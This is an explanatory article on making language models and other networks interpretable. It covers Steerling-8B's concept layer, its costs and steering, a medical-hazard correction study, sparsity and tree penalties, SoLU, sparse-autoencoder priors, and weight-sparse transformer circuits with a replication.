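The final list has 33,732 labels. Roughly 33,600 describe content, and the others cover tone, references to demographic groups and a few categories relevant to safety. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%.

The labels became less accurate at each stage. A language model rated them from 1 (absent from the text) to 5 (central to it), giving the original tags an average of 3.62 and the merged concepts 3.50. The labels that the smaller model assigned to new text, which Steerling learned from, averaged 2.94, just under the level for "moderately present".

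Guide Labs also showed nine annotators lists of words that were unusually common in the text labelled with each of 100 concepts. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts.

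The pipeline seems to name groups of words well when the words have something in common. The study covered a tiny part of the library and did not test what the concepts mean inside Steerling. To test this, Madsen and colleagues looked at which tokens each concept makes more likely and had a language model rate how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average score was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do.

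### An exact sum

Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in, usually beginning with the ones it can predict most confidently. Its training blanks out tokens throughout the text, so the model learns to treat a blank as missing information. A blank is therefore a natural baseline for measuring the influence of a word in the prompt.

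The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores possible tokens. It divides the transformer's final hidden state *h* into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The named part k̂ is a sum of learned vectors, one per named concept, each multiplied by that concept's activation (between 0 and 1). The unnamed part û is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

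Every token *y* in the vocabulary has its own list of weights W_y, and its score is the dot product of those weights with the hidden state. The score therefore splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

The named part splits further into one contribution per concept. If "tenant–landlord law" has an activation of 0.5 and its vector has a dot product of 4 with the weights for "deposit", the concept adds 2 to that token's score. Setting the activation to zero, with everything else fixed, lowers the score by exactly 2.

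This exactness is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the residual is defined as *h* minus the other two parts. The sum would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual could leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To discourage this, they train the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones miss, and they randomly drop part of the residual during training.

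They add up the absolute sizes of the three contributions to a token's score and calculate the share that comes from concepts. This share averages 87.6%, and the residual makes up the other 12.4%. The 87.6% includes both named and unnamed concepts, so the share from named concepts is at most that and could be much smaller.

The calculation also doesn't account for contributions that cancel out. Suppose the named concepts add 2 to a score, the unnamed concepts subtract 2, and the residual adds 0.5. The final score is 0.5, the same as the residual's contribution, but the measure attributes 4/4.5 = 89% to the concepts.

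A more direct check is to remove the residual, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. But in an earlier comparison, Madsen and colleagues found that a version without a residual lost enough capability that they kept the residual. It therefore appears to matter for some of what the model does.

The unnamed concepts are harder to interpret than the named ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes finding their meanings after training by checking which tokens they make more likely. Such post-hoc explanations carry much the same risk of error as labelling the entries of a sparse autoencoder. The unnamed concepts can also duplicate information in the named ones. Training penalises this overlap, but Madsen and colleagues' measure of it rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when they later trained the model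 to follow instructions.

To limit leakage, the developers at first replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels before the final step. They gradually did this less often, first half of the time and then never, because no labels are available when people use the model. The concept loss still pulls the activations towards their labels, but once the true labels are no longer substituted, the prediction loss can also push extra information into the activations.

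Even a perfect set of concepts would explain only the last step of the computation. An ordinary transformer produces the hidden state from which the model calculates the concepts' activations, much as a transformer calculates the weights in a Backpack model. A reader can see from the sum how much "tenant–landlord law" contributed to a word, but not why that concept was active.

### What the concept layer costs

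Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion, with more mathematics and code. The second stage also repaired mistakes from the first. Late in the first stage, the model was training on text that was mostly blanked out, and its scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, had fallen by about a quarter from their peak.

Madsen and colleagues compared the result with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

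| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

When the company says Steerling comes within about 10% of these models, it means their average score of 57.8. Steerling beats the two weakest and scores 23% below the best. The version trained to follow instructions is further behind. It averages 33.6 on a different set of tests, where five comparable models average 45.4.

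These comparisons can't isolate how much the concept layer worsens performance, because the models also differ in their data, training methods and compute. The scaling experiments measure this more directly. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right models and blank-filling models, each with and without the concept layer, at several sizes and amounts of compute. They then fitted curves showing how the lowest achievable loss fell as compute increased.

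For left-to-right models, ten times as much compute reduced the loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. For blank-filling models, the figures were 11% and 15%. The researchers' explanation is that the improvement looks steeper with the concept layer because the smallest models with concepts perform unusually badly. The list of concepts has the same length at every size, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling's. Extrapolating the curves without allowing for this would predict that the concept layer's disadvantage shrinks with scale and that models with concepts eventually overtake ordinary ones.

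Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had earlier called interpretability a "fixed tax" because the curves for models with and without concepts were almost parallel across three sizes. Both sets of experiments suggest that the penalty for using concepts does not grow with scale, at least within the range they cover.

Madsen and colleagues describe that range as three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these. The curve for smaller models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a fairly good prediction of how a model with concepts performs at 8 billion parameters. It doesn't show how an ordinary model with the same data and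 compute would have performed, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using concepts.

In the same experiments, larger training runs made the concepts easier to detect, reduced the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, and increased the share of each score that came from concepts. These results are encouraging, although the measures have the limits described above.

### Changing what the model writes

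Guide Labs presents the concepts as both explanations and controls. To steer the model towards a concept, the developers add that concept's vector to the hidden state in many of the transformer's layers. The change passes through further layers before reaching the final sum, so the exact formula doesn't give its full effect.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored the output's quality and how strongly it expressed the concept, each from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.02 to 0.78 and lowered quality from 1.63 to 1.37.

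Putting a concept on the path to the output did not by itself make it a reliable control. Madsen and colleagues report that in the first stage of training, steering worked poorly for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the researchers pushed them. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance between expressing the concept and text quality. The model had learned to detect concepts in text, but it had not been trained on concept vectors added from outside. The second stage included short phases that trained it to respond to such vectors, and its steering scores improved.

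### An attempt to correct medical errors

In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues independently tested Steerling (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026). They gave it 400 descriptions of patients or messages from patients, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed action. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest came from real patient encounters. The model had to identify hazards and recommend what to do. The researchers counted a hazard as detected if the response contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "urgent care".

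Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards. The researchers then tried to correct its errors in the cases the physician had written, where it had detected 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, they chose 20 named concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, and held them at fixed values while the model wrote its response. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen concepts.

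| Change to 20 concepts | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Detected hazards lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard-related concepts set to high but realistic values | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Choosing relevant concepts worked no better than choosing random ones, and both did more harm than good. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to correct a model by adjusting a few named concepts.

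It is difficult to say why the corrections failed because Steerling performed poorly before any change. It raised an alarm for 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely distinguish the two. Nguyen notes that the released version was a base model, which Guide Labs had not trained to follow instructions, yet the task depended on an instruction to act as a triage assistant.

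The changes may even be mostly random variation. If each rerun independently had the same 36% chance of raising an alarm that the model originally showed for these hazards, about 30 of the 85 missed hazards would become detections and about 30 of the 47 detections would disappear. The results for random concepts, 26 and 29, are close to this.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the edits failed because the concepts contribute almost nothing, noting that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. But Steerling is designed to use only a few concepts at a time. The remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27 per case, close to the model's limit of 32 named concepts per token. The failure is better explained by another of their findings, that the chosen concepts were almost equally active when the model detected a hazard (0.053 on average) and when it missed one (0.051).

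The study also tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. Strengthening features from a sparse autoencoder changed none of its answers. Adding a direction that separated detected from missed hazards corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of 65 detections. However, the researchers could not complete the random control at that strength.

A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with a score of 98%, where chance is 50%, but the model's answers detected only 45% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues interpret this as a large gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a better method of reading the responses raised detection to 73%. A probe could also have scored about 83% just by recognising the source of each case, since hazards made up 66% of the physician-written cases but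 only 6% of the real ones.

They also misdescribe Steerling's 33,732 labels as "medical concepts". By the developers' count, only about 8% of them, or roughly 2,700, concern medicine, so the study tested a general vocabulary on a specialised task. They further attribute a language model with more than 33,000 medical concepts to Sun and colleagues, whose CB-LLM was a separate project.

The central technical claim about Steerling is that each token's score is an exact sum of contributions, and that changing a concept in this sum has a predictable immediate effect. The medical study looked for phrases in responses of up to 300 tokens, where each token affects the ones that follow. It didn't measure token scores, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

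The study bears more directly on Guide Labs' practical claims. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes fixing a harmful output by finding and suppressing the concepts behind it. Basu and colleagues chose concepts by comparing groups of cases, without tracing each wrong answer to its causes, so they did not test exactly that procedure. It is also easier to suppress a topic the model is writing about than to supply a medical judgement it failed to make. A fairer test would use the version trained to follow instructions, on a task it can already do reasonably well, and trace each error to particular concepts before changing them.

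## Can a training penalty make a network easier to read?

Developers can also leave a network's architecture alone and use regularisation to change what training aims for:

loss = task error + λ × penalty.

The task error is the usual training loss, the penalty measures a property that the developers want less of, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the error. Suppose one network has an error of 0.100 and a penalty of 50, and another has an error of 0.102 and a penalty of 20. With λ = 0.00001 the totals are 0.1005 and 0.1022, so training favours the first network. With λ = 0.0001 they are 0.105 and 0.104, so training favours the second. Whether the favoured network is easier to read depends on what the penalty measures.

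### Small weights and zero weights

The most common penalties concern the size of the weights. L2 adds up their squares and L1 adds up their absolute values. To see the difference, take a single weight *w* whose best value for the task is *t*:

L1: ½(w − t)² + λ|w|
L2: ½(w − t)² + ½λw²

Under L1, the loss is lowest when *w* is *t* moved towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. Under L2, it is lowest at t/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1:

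| Best value for the task | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |

An L1 penalty pulls a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight gets, so weak connections end up with a weight of zero and a reader can ignore them. The pull of an L2 penalty fades as the weight shrinks, so weak connections survive too.

L1 can also favour one network over another that produces the same outputs and has the same L2 penalty. For example, rotating part of a network's internal space by 45 degrees can turn the direction (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71) without changing any output. The L2 penalty is 1 in both cases, but the L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.41, so training with L1 favours the version that represents the direction with a single neuron.

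A more direct penalty is L0, which counts the non-zero weights. With λ = 0.01, L0 leaves the weight of 0.3 unchanged, because removing it would add 0.045 to the error and reduce the penalty by only 0.01. It removes the weight of 0.05, because doing so adds only about 0.001 to the error. Unlike L1, L0 doesn't shrink the weights it keeps.

L0 is hard to minimise. Changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.29 leaves the count the same, so the usual training algorithm gets no signal about whether to raise or lower the weight. Trying every combination of connections is infeasible, since even 300 weights allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The usual solution is to give each part of the network an adjustable score and pass it through a smooth function that runs from 0 to 1. The sum of the outputs approximates a count, and training can lower it gradually. Gao and colleagues warn that strong sparsity constraints can still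 complicate training and make a model less expressive or less robust.

### Decisions that fit a short flowchart

A network with few weights can still make decisions that nobody could work through by hand. In 2017, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard helped design two penalties that target the decisions themselves.

*Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) bases its penalty on decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions such as "is the patient's breathing rate above 20?". The procedure fits a tree that reproduces the network's yes-or-no answers on training examples. The penalty is the average number of questions needed to classify an example with the tree. A slight change in one weight usually leaves the tree unchanged, which is the same obstacle as with L0. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to estimate the average number of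 questions from the main network's weights, and penalised this smooth estimate. Training took less than twice as long as with L2.

One test used hourly records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Among networks that a tree of 2 to 10 questions could imitate, those trained with the tree penalty scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those trained with L1 or L2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A clinician found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because its questions were about breathing. The tree for predicting deaths looked stranger because it gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure, which would have been hard for the clinician to spot in the network's weights.

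But the tree is still a separate model from the network the hospital would use. The two agreed on 81% of test patients for deaths in hospital and on 93% for the best-matched outcome. So for almost one in five patients, a doctor who used the tree to explain the network's prediction of death or survival would find a reason for the opposite prediction. Even these figures may overstate how well the tree captures the network's behaviour. If a network predicted survival for 80% of patients, a tree that always predicted survival would agree with it 80% of the time. The penalty makes a network easier to explain, but the explanation is still post-hoc and can be unfaithful.

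In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) dealt with cases where a single tree fits badly. They divided the inputs in advance into regions that people can understand and regularised the network to resemble a small tree within each one.

### Ruling out a wrong reason

The other Harvard penalty uses a person's knowledge of what should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked people to mark the irrelevant parts of an input and penalised the network for being sensitive to them. For one example, the penalty is

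Σ_d ( A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k )²,

where A_d is 1 if someone has marked input *d* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_k is the probability that the network gives to class *k*. The derivative measures how fast the network's log-probabilities change when input *d* changes slightly.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, because it had learned to use the square. When the squares were marked as irrelevant during training, a network of the same design got 96% of the test images right, the same as when the design was trained and tested on digits without squares.

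Marking every image would be expensive, but it may not be necessary. One experiment used small coloured images that either of two rules could classify. Marking about 1,000 of them, or 5% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other. When every training batch included marked examples, 50 were enough.

If nobody knows which inputs to mark, developers can use the method to generate alternative networks. They train a network, mark the inputs it was most sensitive to, train another that must avoid them, and repeat. An expert can then choose among several accurate networks that rely on different evidence, which puts the Rashomon effect to practical use. On the digits, the second network already avoided the squares and recovered full accuracy.

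However, the slope at one point is a poor guide to how the output responds to larger changes. A ReLU that computes max(0, x − 0.5) has a slope of zero at x = 0.2, yet raising x to 1 changes its output. A network could satisfy the penalty on its training examples and still respond to the marked inputs elsewhere. Ross and colleagues also note that irrelevant inputs can be hard to mark when the inputs are individual pixels.

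*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) later grouped this penalty with other methods that train a network using users' corrections to its explanations. These methods can stop a network from using a shortcut that someone has noticed, but the rest of its computation may be as opaque as before.

### Charging for long connections

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the network's outputs nor its L1 penalty. A diagram of the network may therefore be tangled even when few connections remain.

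Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, broke this tie by giving every neuron a position in space, as in a brain. Their brain-inspired modular training charges each connection for its strength times its length:

penalty = Σ d_ij |w_ij|,

where d_ij is the distance between neurons *i* and *j*. If two layers are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.5 between neurons directly in line costs 0.05. If the neurons are also 1 unit apart sideways and distance is the sum of the two gaps, it costs 0.55. When sideways distance counts for nothing, the penalty reduces to ordinary L1. Gradual training can get stuck with long connections, so at regular intervals the method also swaps pairs of neurons where this shortens the wiring.

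In one test, a network was trained to compute two formulas at once, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split visibly into two separate parts, one for each formula, but its error rose by 28%. On two other sets of formulas the error rose about eightfold and elevenfold, though from very small values, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

A module visible in a network's diagram does not always have a separate function. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. The diagram showed three modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers compare this to majority voting, but if three voters were each usually right, the vote would usually still be right without one of them. Each module must have supplied information that the other two lacked. Removing modules revealed this dependence,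 which the diagram did not show.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied the method to automated circuit discovery, in which software searches for the connections behind a behaviour. Other work on modular networks gives reason for caution. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, cites image classifiers trained to form clusters of neurons. The circuits for individual classes became smaller, but the clusters were no more specialised for particular classes.

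### Features hidden in small activations

Penalties can also apply to activations. An L1 penalty on activations adds up their absolute values and is meant to make fewer neurons active for each input. But training can lower the penalty in a ReLU network without making any more neurons inactive. If all of a layer's activations are divided by ten and the next layer's weights are multiplied by ten, the penalty falls by 90% and the outputs stay the same. Developers have to limit the weights as well to prevent this.

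Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, tested whether such penalties make image classifiers easier to read. For each neuron, their tool SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, cropped to the relevant part. A separate vision model measures how similar the crops are. A neuron is clear if its crops resemble one another, polysemantic if they fall into dissimilar groups, and redundant if another neuron has similar crops. In studies with more than 218 people, the tool's measures of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements.

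An L1 penalty on activations improved the scores for clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy. Dropout switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. In one network it made neurons clearer but also more redundant, presumably because other neurons had to cover for any that were switched off. This extra redundancy could make ablations harder to interpret. Dropout hardly changed two networks of another design.

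These scores describe how neurons behave when they are strongly active. An earlier experiment at the AI company Anthropic shows why that may not be enough. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a language model instead of adding a penalty, but with much the same aim. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

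SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Large values suppress small ones. A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons is weakened. This should make the network more likely to give features their own neurons.

On its own, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored the performance. Such a step shifts a layer's values to an average of zero and rescales them to a standard size. With four neurons, and leaving out the step's learned adjustments:

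| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature in the second row looks about a tenth as strong as the feature in the first. Normalisation then gives both rows the same overall magnitude. Someone who looked only at strong activations after SoLU would miss the second feature, although later layers receive it at full strength.

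Elhage and colleagues compared neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models without knowing which were which. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons in samples of 60, which could easily be chance.

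They then looked at weaker activations. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This informal check covered only one neuron in detail, but the result fits the idea that the model was passing other features through in small activations. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many features they had not understood before. They later became more pessimistic about their measure and concluded that strong activations are a poor guide for designing networks whose neurons each have one meaning.

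The same doubt applies to the SemanticLens results, which are also based on the strongest activations. The L1 penalty may well have made those neurons more specific across their full range of activations. Sampling weak activations too would show whether it did.

### Sparser weights without simpler decisions

Zhang tested whether sparse weights make a network's decisions simpler. Zhang pruned a trained vision transformer, which classifies images, by removing the 70% or 90% of weights that seemed to matter least, then trained it further, which recovered some of the lost accuracy. Further training alone can change a network, so Zhang also gave it to an unpruned copy.

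For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belonged to the class. The model has 74,160 nodes, which are individual activations and parts of attention heads. The search set all other nodes to their average values and used the smooth version of L0 to penalise the number it kept. Zhang compared circuits only after trimming them to reproduce their own models equally well, because a less accurate circuit can always be smaller.

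| | Unpruned | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Weights in a class's circuit | baseline | about 3 times fewer | about 9 times fewer |
| Nodes in a class's circuit | 15.0% of all nodes | slightly more | slightly more |

Pruning made the weights more modular, so they divided more cleanly into groups. The circuits contained fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. Measured in nodes, the pruned models' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, and the circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much as before. To understand a single class, a reader would have to understand about 11,000 nodes in the unpruned model, and several hundred more after pruning.

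To test whether the search had found the wrong nodes, Zhang pruned a model without retraining it, then restored the removed weights that lay inside a class's original circuit. This undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere did. The circuits therefore do contain much of what the decisions depend on.

The result is good evidence against treating sparse weights as a sign of simple decisions. It is weaker evidence about penalties during training, because the weights were removed only after the network had learned to classify images. However, when Leo Gao's team kept language models sparse throughout training, the models had much smaller circuits than dense ones.

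### The penalties inside sparse autoencoders

Post-hoc tools have penalties of their own. A standard sparse autoencoder minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|h_i|,

where *x* is an activation of the language model, x̂ is its reconstruction and the h_i are the strengths of the dictionary entries. The second term is L1, so it both removes weak entries and understates the strength of the ones it keeps, just as it turned 0.3 into 0.2 above. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries instead. Autoencoders also commonly fix the length of each dictionary direction, which closes the loophole of shrinking every h_i and lengthening the directions to compensate.

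A penalty that gives entries recognisable meanings may not make them useful for controlling the network's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They scored each autoencoder on how well a language model could describe its entries and on how well strengthening an entry steered the output towards that entry's concept. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, so in a random pair, the autoencoder with the more describable entries was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when they used only entries chosen for their large effect on the next token.

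The sum in an autoencoder's penalty also carries an assumption about language. Statisticians can read a penalty as a prior, a statement about which solutions are likely before anyone sees the data. Minimising λR(h) amounts to assuming that a set of strengths *h* has a probability proportional to exp(−λR(h)). For two tokens, the penalties add up, and

exp(−λ[R(h₁) + R(h₂)]) = exp(−λR(h₁)) × exp(−λR(h₂)).

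Multiplying probabilities in this way treats the tokens as independent. The training objective therefore assumes that the features at one token are unrelated to those at the next, and that the typical number of active features stays the same throughout a text.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared this assumption with the activations of two language models. The previous 500 tokens predicted up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation, and more dimensions were needed to describe the activations as a text went on. An autoencoder can still return related features for neighbouring words, because the data can outweigh a prior, but its training doesn't encourage it to use the connection between them.

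Lubana and colleagues built an alternative that splits each activation into two parts. An attention step predicts one part from the preceding text, and a sparse autoencoder describes the other part, which is new. Only the new part has to be sparse and independent over time. The method reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary autoencoders did.

In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "the old" are the people and "man" is the verb, ordinary autoencoder features grouped the words according to the misleading reading, with "old" describing "man". The predictable part grouped them correctly. In stories, the predictable part gave similar descriptions to words from the same event, while ordinary autoencoders mostly grouped repeated words together.

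The method partly builds in the result for stories, because the predictable part combines information from earlier tokens and so tends to change slowly. The ambiguous sentences are a better test, because a description could change slowly without identifying the right verb. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their method still assumes new information arrives independently at each token, which may also be false.

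## Do networks with very few connections have circuits people can trust?

A sparsity penalty discourages connections without fixing their number, while a hard limit sets the number in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code under such a limit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, the weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.3, 0.1) would become (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0). The next step can change any weight, including those at zero, so a removed connection returns if its weight is now among the largest. The limit tightens gradually, usually over the first half of training, and the sparsest models end with about 1 weight in 1,000 non-zero. They also tried a smooth approximation of L0 (the count of non-zero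 weights), which gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

A network with so few connections per neuron can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. One part of the model stays dense: a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the token just before it. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

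### Finding the smallest circuit that works

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. A node in these circuits is only one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

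To find a circuit, the researchers prune nodes from the trained model without changing its weights. Each node gets a switch, and an algorithm adjusts the switches to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data. The researchers aim for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

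They then compared sparse and dense models that predicted ordinary code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The circuits were sufficient, since they still did the tasks with everything else frozen. They were also necessary, because freezing only the circuit made performance much worse.

The researchers mainly measure size by counting edges. This can make sparse networks look simpler than counting nodes would, as it did for Zhang's pruned image classifiers.

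Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its loss and its circuits. Removing more weights at a fixed width made the circuits smaller but the loss worse. Gao and colleagues have not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

A more basic obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because the fastest processing units on an Nvidia H100 chip, which have about 16 times the throughput of the rest of the chip, multiply dense blocks of numbers and can't exploit zeros scattered at random. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

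### Nine connections for closing a quote

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. In one sparse model, a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges predicts the correct closing quote almost perfectly.

In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer copies the type of quote to the end of the string. Like any attention head, it computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can look back to. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, uses a softmax to turn the scores into shares, and adds up the values in proportion to those shares. In this head, the first neuron's signal provides the key and the second's provides the value.

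Suppose the opening quote gets a score of 6 and 20 other tokens each get 0. The quote then receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95, and the positive output favours a closing double quote.

The query seems to be the same whatever the text. To check this, the researchers replaced it with a constant across all the training data. This increased the loss less than a fifth as much as removing the query did.

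The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. The circuit therefore explains how the model closes quotes, but not everything these components do. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data. It is also one of the easier cases, because the researchers chose the three tasks they studied closely for circuits that looked simple. They spent about a day on each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

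### A counter that fails on long lists

Another task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat, as in `[1, 2]`, or two if it is nested, as in `[[1, 2]]`. The sparse model's solution is cruder than a programmer's. A channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold to choose between one bracket and two.

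The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets, so the circuit should make particular mistakes. With made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one | two |
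| Flat list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two | one |

The researchers tried both kinds of misleading input, and the model made the predicted mistakes. On long lists they confirmed this with the whole model, not just the pruned circuit, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

This is the most convincing result in the work. The circuit predicted how the full network would behave on inputs not used to find it, as the highest level of Shi and colleagues' scale requires. But the published diagram, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simplified. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and the researchers rescaled two signals by hand to make up for parts they considered redundant.

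### A circuit for a meaningless task

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces internal values with values from other inputs. But they thought freezing nodes at their average values was unlikely to make a network look more interpretable than it was.

In February 2026, Jacob Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published a replication that casts doubt on this. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. He measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had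 smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The original result therefore mostly holds up and does not depend entirely on counting edges.

Drori then changed the first task so that the "correct" word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No good language model continues a sentence this way, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes.

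Pruning can create a rule like this by removing one side of a balance. Suppose two nodes affect the score for "is":

| | After a male name | After a female name |
|---|---|---|
| Node A adds | +2 | 0 |
| Node B adds | −2 | 0 |
| Whole network | 0 | 0 |
| Network with B removed | +2 | 0 |

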